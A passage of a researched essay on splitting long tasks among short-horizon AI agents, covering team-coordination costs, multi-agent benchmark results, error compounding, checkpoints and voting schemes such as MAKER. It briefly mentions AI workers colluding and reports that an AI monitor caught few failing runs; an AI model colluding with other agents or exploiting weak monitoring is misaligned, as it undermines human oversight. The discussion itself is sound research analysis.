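The costs were comparable. The middle row suggests that being able to delegate is not enough, since the agent that performed so poorly could also call copies of itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a recursive version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, beat the ordinary GPT-5 on difficult long texts and cost less per question. It attributes the gain to context rot, the tendency of models to become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when all of it fits. A copy that sees only a short piece avoids this. The extra labour that made Ought's trees so slow can therefore be worthwhile with a language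 model.

But in these tasks the text already contains everything the workers need, the question does not change, and the researchers know the right answers. The copy that received the original question also stays until the end, so one worker works on the problem from start to finish, even if it reads only part of the material. The results are good evidence that a model can divide up a large amount of reading. They are much weaker evidence that it could divide up the design of the compiler's intermediate representation, where the facts that matter do not yet exist.

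### Whether the players were to blame

Supporters of factored cognition can reply that the human experiments went badly because the players were beginners with poor tools. This is largely true of the relay, whose players varied greatly in skill, rarely worked on more than a few problems, and inherited bugs from strangers. Inexperience also mattered in the CrowdCode study, where developers usually finished a microtask in about a minute and a half, but took five and a half minutes on one of an unfamiliar type and did it worse. Identical copies of a model would not differ in skill, and AI developers could train them on thousands of handoffs.

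Lack of practice and tools explains Ought's later results less well. By the autumn of 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on its experiments, using purpose-built software, and some had devised and written up strategies. The trees still grew too large and the judges still disagreed. Both problems could reflect how hard it is to learn to divide questions in a few months, whereas people have had centuries to learn how to work alone. But the failures Ought described in most detail came from the material. A judge with more practice still could not have known what a review said outside the extract, and a player with better software would still have had to understand the program to find its one wrong line.

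Practice and tools therefore probably explain much of the wasted labour but less of the lost information. The trials in which short tasks worked best, at NTT and in Ought's 2023 work on scientific papers, support this reading. In both, someone who could see the whole problem chose the pieces, and the workers did not have to reconstruct it from their parts.

Nobody seems to have had the same trained players solve matched problems alone, in hour-long turns, and in ten-minute turns. That comparison would show how much each explanation contributes. AI models would make good subjects because a researcher can give them all the same skill and erase their memory after each turn. The problems would have to be much harder than Project Euler's.

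## The cost of coordinating many workers

A relay saves no calendar time, however many people take part, because only one person works at a time. A project could finish sooner with many workers on it at once, and cheap AI workers make that affordable. But the workers have to keep each other informed, and the effort this takes can grow faster than the team.

If any two members of a team may need to talk, a team of *n* people has

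*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

possible channels between pairs. Ten people have 45 and 50 people have 1,225, so a team five times as large has 27 times as many channels.

Suppose each member of a team works a 40-hour week and spends half an hour of it talking to each of the others. Ten people each spend four and a half hours talking, which leaves the team 355 hours for other work. Forty people have 820 hours left, but 50 have only 775, and 81 would spend the whole week talking. Real teams avoid this because most members don't need to talk to most of the others. Dividing the 50 into five groups of ten, whose leaders talk to each other, reduces the number of pairs who talk from 1,225 to 235. But this works only if members of different groups rarely need each other, and the jet-engine teams at Pratt & Whitney missed about half of the dependencies that crossed group boundaries.

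Routing all communication through one orchestrator reduces the channels to one per worker, but the orchestrator must then handle every message. A human orchestrator who spent half an hour a week on each worker would fill a 40-hour week with 80 workers. An AI orchestrator reads faster, but the workers' reports fill up its context window.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even a team that communicated for free could not speed up work that has to happen in sequence. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel processors in 1967. If a share *p* of a job can be done in parallel, *n* workers can finish the job at most

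1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as one worker. Suppose the compiler takes 1,000 hours of work, and one designer must spend the first 100 on the intermediate representation before anyone else can start. Ten workers then share the other 900 hours, and the project takes 190 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred workers take 109 hours. No number of workers can get below 100 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds ten.

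Amdahl's formula leaves out the time workers need to learn the project. If each of the hundred workers first spends 17 hours on this, the project takes 126 hours instead of 109. That is still nearly eight times as fast as one worker, but total labour rises from 1,000 hours to 2,700.

The limit applies to calendar time and does not determine whether short-horizon workers could do the job at all. They might get through the designer's 100 hours one after another, if the design survived the handoffs, but adding more of them would not speed up that stage. Follow-the-sun shifts could speed it up in principle, but they have few documented successes.

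The same formula applies when one stage of a job gets faster, with *n* as the factor by which that stage speeds up. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula implies that coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

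That estimate is rough because the 180% is the top of a range, a count of releases does not measure how much each one contains, and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary. But if review and testing are the slow stages, a project that hires a thousand short-horizon programmers will mostly accumulate unreviewed work.

### Adding people to a late project

The best-known claim about team size comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. New people have to learn the project, those who know it have to stop and teach them, and the larger team has more lines of communication to maintain. Brooks called the claim an outrageous oversimplification.

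Adding people to a project can shorten or delay it, depending on how much work remains. Suppose five programmers have ten weeks of work left and their manager adds five more. For the first four weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of an experienced programmer's time. The team completes ten person-weeks of work in that period, and the ten people finish the remaining 40 in another four weeks. The project ends after eight weeks instead of ten, but uses 80 person-weeks of labour instead of 50. If the original team had only five weeks of work left, adding the same five people would delay the project by half a week. In this example, adding people helps if the original team has more than six weeks of work left and hurts if it has less.

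A 2019 column in Communications of the ACM rejects the law as "a definition of bad management". It relies on a survey by Steve McConnell, a writer on software estimation, who compared several published studies and cost models. They all start from a nominal schedule, which is the optimum given by cost estimation. Their estimates of how much it costs to finish sooner differ, but in all of them extra staff can shorten the schedule by at most 25%. A project with a nominal schedule of twelve months can therefore finish in nine months at the earliest.

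This counts against Brooks's law as a general rule about staffing, though Brooks was writing only about late projects. But it also supports his underlying point, since a competent manager with unlimited money can speed up a project by only a third. Some of McConnell's curves are cost models rather than measurements, and they concern ordinary human teams. The survey found no agreement on whether a smaller team that takes longer costs less.

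A project staffed by short-horizon workers would consist entirely of newcomers. None of them would know enough to teach the others, so nobody would lose time teaching. In the example, anyone who stayed only four weeks would leave just as they became useful.

### Testing Amdahl's law on AI teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, preprint March 2026, published in PNAS that November) tests whether teams of AI agents obey the laws that apply to networks of computers. In the preprint, teams of one to five agents worked on three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and a program that draws an image. Each job had twenty subtasks with a test for each.

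The researchers made three versions of every job. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain, each depending on the one before, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers treated these versions as 90%, 50% and 20% parallel, so under Amdahl's law five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

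When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained most on the parallel jobs and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel jobs, teams generally fell short of Amdahl's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

The teams did much worse when the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated with each other.

| | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
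|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |

A typical team that organised itself was slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's changes by editing the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. Larger teams sent more messages, and in some rounds the agents only exchanged messages. Self-organised teams lost less time waiting for a slow member because others could pick up unfinished work, but this saved only about a second per round.

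Teams also used far more computing. On the serial jobs, teams with assigned subtasks processed on average 5.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but worked only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

The better results depended on the researchers knowing in advance which subtasks depended on which others. In a real project, someone has to work that out, and the engineer in Eppinger's studies needed about a month to chart 50 tasks. The jobs were also small enough for one agent to finish, so the study measured the overhead of sharing work, not what a team could do that one agent could not.

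### One agent or several on the same budget

Comparisons between a team of agents and a single agent often favour the team because it uses more computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed that advantage by giving both the same total computing budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. A later revision covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement.

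There were five arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, several agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The third was a centralised team, in which an orchestrator handed out work and checked the results. The fourth was a decentralised team, in which the agents debated with each other. The fifth was a hybrid team, which had both an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

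The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
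| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read a company's filings, another can read the news and regulation, and a third can examine its operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up a budget meant for thinking.

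Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the benchmarks. They also needed many more steps. A single agent took about 7 per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The researchers estimated that the number of steps rises roughly as team size to the power 1.7, nearly as fast as the number of pairs of agents, though they fitted that curve to averages for only a few arrangements. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven and worse in larger ones.

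The study's most quoted figures are Kim and colleagues' estimates that errors grew 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the answers. The researchers derived these figures from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra computing that coordination failures cause. The figures do not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent agents failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54%, and single agents 53%. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error growth by itself did not significantly predict success, though it seemed to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well.

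### The point at which extra agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped being useful once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. An agent that is usually right gains little from working with other agents, but the communication takes just as much work. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

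The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict success from the AI's capability, the number of tools, the size of the team and measures of its coordination. The model's cross-validated R-squared was a modest 0.373, meaning it accounted for about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. A much simpler version with only capability, tools and team size reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full model was better at ranking arrangements, and identified the best one for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, compared with 54% for a model that used only the AI's capability and 20% for guessing.

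Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not seen. Six benchmarks are too few to support general conclusions about kinds of task, and most of the statistical effects disappeared when the researchers allowed for the small number. The success rate of a single agent remained the most reliable predictor. The final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle.

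Equal budgets are right for testing whether dividing the work helps, but less suited to judging a scheme that relies on plentiful cheap labour. Greenblatt's version of the decomposed time horizon allows up to 100 times the normal labour, and a Minecraft team with 100 times the budget might well have matched the single agent, though wastefully. The models in the study are also old, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

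*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, describes a test with newer models and no limit on the team's budget. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, once alone and once as a lead agent that could direct up to five helpers at a time. Vals AI ran both setups at medium and maximum effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. Each application's score is the share of its tests that passed.

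| Model and effort | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

Only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort improved by a statistically significant amount when it worked in a team. This partly fits the 45% rule, since every agent scored far above that threshold alone. But GPT-6 Sol at medium effort already scored 77.6% alone, so a team can help a good agent if it is allowed to spend two and a half times as much. Letting GPT-6 Sol reason for longer on its own raised the score more than adding a team did, though it cost more and took three times as long.

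Most of the extra money went on reading. At every step, the system resends each helper's copy of the specification and its work so far to the model. At maximum effort, Claude's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while a single agent read 55 million. Claude's teams were slower because the lead usually wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. GPT-6 Sol's lead split the work within minutes and tested the result itself. Vals AI ran each setup only once. Web applications are also a fairly favourable case for teams, because they divide naturally into parts such as a database and an interface.

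### Folding helpers back into one agent

Many companies build AI products around subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as a separate copy of the model that starts fresh, does one task and returns only its result. A subagent is therefore a short-horizon worker, and the main agent that sends it out keeps running after it finishes.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised business customers to move much of this work back into the main agent. Companies often gave every department its own subagent, copying their organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialists in its customer-facing agent and found it hard to keep their tone consistent and their answers quick. In several comparisons, a single agent that loaded instructions only when needed often did better than either a set of subagents or one enormous set of instructions,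 and often cost less.

*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the failures that Anthropic's advice against using too many subagents was meant to fix. Every handoff between agents passes on a summary that loses details, and each department improves its own part while nobody measures the whole. One customer's system became roughly twice as fast after the change. Anthropic did not name its customers, and cases selected by a supplier are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but these cases agree with Kim's results on tasks that a single agent already does well.

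Anthropic still recommends subagents when one agent's context window becomes so crowded that its work gets measurably worse, or when several tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their working notes afterwards. It also recommends them when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) likewise warns against using dozens of specialists, and thinks subagents are mainly useful for saving space in the main agent's context. He also thinks parallel subagents can speed up edits considerably if the files don't depend on each other.

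All of this advice keeps one agent that sees the project from start to finish. Without that agent, the others have to coordinate among themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when one calls another with a defined request and gets back a defined result, but have trouble working together as equals over a long period. In one experiment, four agents had to make a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right.

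Those agents lost the decisive fact because the one holding it did not press it or the others did not believe it. The number of channels was not the problem, since they could talk as much as they needed to. Coding agents have similar trouble. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best ones lose nearly half their capability when two share the work. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models may overcome some of this, though Azhar and Warren do not know why it did so well.

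### Teams that do better than one agent

Some teams solve more problems than agents working independently. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in different arrangements. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%, though the step from 57% to 78% is only five more solutions. In the best arrangement, agents explored alternative approaches and a group of them checked every promising answer, whereas a simpler system tended to stick to one line of reasoning. Mathematics also suits teams because agents can check a proof they didn't find themselves, which helps explain why hundreds of agents can work together on formal proofs.

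A shared record can replace the lead agent and most of the conversation between agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) describes a system in which agents take tasks from a common queue and publish each finding where all the others can see it. Any agent can then build on the finding or correct it without waiting for a leader to pass it on. On long programming tasks and software repairs, the system was up to 17.5 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative, and up to 2.49 times as fast as the ordinary agent software it was built on.

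This appears to contradict Mieczkowski's finding that agents do badly when they organise themselves. Part of the explanation may be that every agent in Mirhoseini's system can see what the others are doing, so two of them are less likely to start the same job or overwrite each other's files. A shared record also needs only one connection per agent, instead of one for every pair of agents.

Each agent still has to read the record, which gets longer, like the notes in Ought's relay, as the work goes on. The agents in Mirhoseini's test of rebuilding programs from scratch had two hours, which is too short to show what the record would look like after several months.

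## How errors build up along a chain of workers and what checkpoints do

Workers who build on earlier work also inherit its mistakes. Suppose a project is a chain of *n* steps, every step has to be right, and each comes out right with probability *p* whatever happened before it. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

*p*^*n*.

If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failed step ruins the whole chain, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand raises the 1,000-step chain's success rate to 37%. This calculation is pessimistic, because real projects survive many small mistakes and people go back and fix others. It is still the usual starting point for explaining why AI agents do worse on longer tasks.

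### Whether AI agents have a half-life

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea to METR's time-horizon data. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of skilled human work. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance. The agent's 50% horizon *h* is then its half-life, and its chance on a task of length *t* is

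2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour ones. Ord's curve has one parameter per agent and METR's has two, but he thought his fitted roughly as well. Under his curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, compared with the quarter that METR measured in early 2025. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would need tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life.

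If Ord is right, splitting a task does not by itself change the risk of failure. Six ten-minute pieces in a row are as risky as one hour-long task, so any gain has to come from checks between the pieces.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. An agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI models go on failing at a higher background rate. In February 2026 Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate.

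Hamilton's curve fits no better than METR's, though, since each was the better fit for seven of the fourteen models he compared. The two curves nearly agree around the 50% horizon but differ greatly at high reliability. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's.

A failure rate that falls over time would put short-horizon workers at a disadvantage, because each new worker would start again at the high initial rate. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and four fresh copies instead do the task in four equal stints with nothing lost in the handoffs, the chance of success stays at 50% when the failure rate is constant. It drops to 30% with κ at 0.6 and to 19% with the human value of 0.37.

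Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objected that such curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task, because they average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls by 27% over the first hour but by only about 6% an hour between the fourth hour and the eighth. The agent seems to improve as it works because it has already failed most of the hard tasks, even though its failure rate on each task is constant.

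Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a two-hour task face as much total risk as one run of an equally difficult four-hour task, so both short runs should succeed about as often as the single long one. If the failure rate rises during a task, the pair should succeed more often than that. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in the pairs for any model. Pairs of runs started at different times indicated a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the same test indicated a rising rate for only three of the five models that allowed it. A broader test of the newer data, using only tasks for which METR had timed a human, indicated a rising rate for none of ten models.

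If a worker's failure rate rises over time, fresh workers would help. If κ were 2, all four stints would succeed 84% of the time instead of 50%. But Zhao's result could also arise because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Nobody yet knows whether replacing the worker partway raises or lowers the risk of failure, even with a perfect handoff.

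Long tasks probably don't fail only because they offer more chances for random error. A constant failure rate doesn't explain why one model has different time horizons in different fields. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post based largely on experience at METR, adds that long tasks need more judgement, more specialised know-how and better time management. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. As the tasks grew, bad plans and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures.

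### What a checkpoint buys

A checkpoint tests a result before the next worker builds on it. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each attempt at a step is right 99% of the time, and a check after every step catches nine errors in ten and sends the step back to be redone. Each attempt then has a 0.9% chance of being wrong and caught, and a 0.1% chance of being wrong and missed. Because caught errors are redone, a finished step is wrong with probability 0.1/99.1, or one in 991. The whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without checks. In general, a check that misses a share *m* of errors allows a chain about 1/*m* times as long with the same odds of success, which here is about ten times as long.

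Where the checks are placed also matters. The next table is for a chain of 1,000 steps, and its labour figures leave out the work of checking.

| When the check happens | Chance that the finished chain is right | Labour, compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.004% | 1 |
| Once, at the end | 0.04% | 10 times |
| Every 100 steps | 20% | 2.3 times |
| Every 10 steps | 35% | 1.09 times |
| Every step | 36% | 1.01 times |

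A single check at the end is nearly useless. Almost every chain is wrong by then, and the check misses one bad chain in ten, so the bad chains that pass far outnumber the good ones. Checking every ten steps is almost as good as checking every step. As with Simon's watchmakers, somebody has to secure the work before a failure becomes likely, but securing it much more often than that adds little.

False alarms do little harm compared with missed errors. If the check also wrongly rejects one good step in ten, labour rises by about 12% and reliability barely changes. A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. If it catches nine in ten of them, the chain can be about a hundred times as long as with no checks.

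The calculation assumes that errors are independent, detectable and reversible. If they are not independent, whoever redoes the step may make the same mistake. If nobody can detect an error soon after it happens, later workers build on it. If an error is irreversible, redoing the step does not repair the damage.

### A million steps without an error

An AI system called MAKER meets all three conditions unusually well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), it solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution at once usually succeed with five or six disks, but their success rate falls to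 zero beyond that.

For each move, MAKER makes several fresh, separate calls to a language model. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other.

To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. If every vote in it is swapped, the wrong answer wins, and the probability of that mirror image is *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so this factor is also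 the overall odds that the right answer wins. The step therefore comes out right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* at 99%, each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
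| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reliability on this scale takes few votes per step. If each vote is right with probability *p*, it moves the lead towards the right answer by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. At *p* = 0.99, a lead of four takes about 4.1 votes. A project with *s* steps needs *s* times as many. To keep the same overall chance of success, the error rate per step must fall in proportion to 1/*s*. Each extra vote of lead divides that rate by 99, so *k* only has to grow with the logarithm of *s*, and the total number of votes grows as *s* ln *s*. A task 99 times as long needs a lead of five instead of four.

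Larger pieces are much more expensive, because two answers agree only if they match on every move. If workers get each move right 99% of the time, Meyerson and colleagues' formula gives a cost for 100-move pieces roughly 2.7 times that of single moves, and for 1,000-move pieces roughly 23,000 times.

MAKER also throws away any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, without trying to repair it. Long replies often meant that the model had become confused. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding such replies hardly changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the errors that can make the vote fail.

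For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes. That lead was enough because the model's error rate was well below 1%. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never made an error on the same step. The system then got all 1,048,575 moves right, though one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The researchers supplied the plan and the step boundaries. They distinguish carrying out a known plan (execution) from finding one (insight), and they tested only execution. In this puzzle, the next worker needs only a list of the disks on each peg, so reading-in takes almost no time. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to measure reliability over many steps.

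Voting also needs answers that can match. Two calls that choose the next move in the puzzle will often give identical replies, but two calls that design a compiler's intermediate representation almost never would. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and treating the division of the task as one more step to vote on. They report promising early results with this approach on multiplying long numbers. They leave open whether all important problems can be cut into steps this small. If most can be, they see a safety advantage, since a worker that sees only one small step is easier to audit and has less opportunity to collude with others.

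### When the votes agree on the wrong answer

*Checkers Jumping* looks like an equally good case. A row of 2*n* + 1 cells has *n* red pieces on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The player must swap the two colours by sliding pieces forward or jumping them over a piece of the other colour. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the best strategy and had them make one move per call, as in MAKER, accepting a move once it had a lead of three votes.

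Most steps were nearly trivial for the models, but a few were very hard. With 12 or more pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on its hardest steps. It usually chose the right piece to move but left one piece out when it copied a long row of identical ones. When a model is wrong more than half the time and its wrong votes agree, voting lowers accuracy. If each vote is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. A later worker cannot correct the error, because it receives a position with a piece missing and has no record of earlier positions.

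Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also called LEAD, starts with several separate votes on the next move. If they all agree, the system accepts the move. Otherwise the model plays out eight moves in a row from both the current position and the previous one. The system discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. These are the results for o4-mini, averaged over 50 attempts.

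| Pieces on each side | Moves needed | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The overlap between continuations mattered most. LEAD solved none of the puzzles with 13 pieces on each side when the overlap was removed, and 28% when the lookahead was removed. Results from GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, suggest why. It got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. A worker who starts at a difficult step can therefore do worse than one who has just worked through the easy steps before it.

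The result is evidence against handing over exactly where the last worker stopped, not against short-horizon workers in general, since LEAD's workers still have very short stints. A project could let each newcomer redo the last few steps before continuing, which would take more work but not require anyone to stay on. LEAD used about 7 million tokens for a 13-piece puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

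Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so a mixed group of voters might avoid some of these failures, though they did not test this. Some of the difficulty may come from how the position is written down. Numbering every piece, as the disks are numbered in the Towers of Hanoi, might stop the models from losing count, but this is also untested.

Errors with a shared cause limit a vote even when each voter is usually right. The limit follows from a formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). If unlimited voters decide by simple majority and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

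Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ measures how far a shared cause pushes all the voters in the same direction. If *p* is 99% and ρ is one half, the majority is still wrong about once in 2,000 steps. A million-step task would then contain some 500 errors however many voters took part, whereas independent voters need only a lead of four.

### Errors that stay hidden

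Anyone who knows the rules of these puzzles can check a move at once, but in realistic work an error may go unnoticed for a long time. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs in which agents worked on command-line tasks. An AI model drafted notes on each run, and two people reviewed it and determined when the decisive error happened.

In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder and got its first error message 21 steps after the mistake.

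Across all the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 of 27. Judging by what happened afterwards, the agent typically had only one more step in which it could still have recovered, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. Misuse of available information accounted for 58% of decisive errors, most often because the agent acted on an unchecked assumption. Lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 33%. The agents used models from 2025 that passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, so newer models should make fewer of these errors. But better models would not necessarily shorten the delay before an error shows, since that depends partly on the task.

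Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error, and the formula *p*^*n* does not allow for recovery. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

The researchers also tested whether another AI model could act as a checkpoint by reading a run as it unfolded. When this monitor knew only the name of the task, it flagged 18% of the runs that could no longer succeed. When it also had the task's requirements, it flagged 29%. It almost never flagged a run before that point. The requirements helped most with errors in which the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. This is a problem for schemes that keep each worker ignorant of the larger project, because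 a checker who is equally ignorant will miss work that is sound in itself but wrong for the project.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs and found that agents were much more likely to make a mistake after a wrong step than after a correct one. In software work, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In other computer tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 84% of the failed software and computer runs, the last step looked correct.

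Part of that jump from 3% to 40% may reflect differences between runs, the problem that Zhao found in METR's curves. Hard tasks produce many wrong steps, so a wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard, not a cause of the next error. Because errors bunch together, *p*^*n* is also a poor guide to the average run. If the software figures held throughout, about 5% of all steps would be wrong, and the formula would give a 25% chance of completing 28 steps without an error. With errors in bunches, the chance is 43%.

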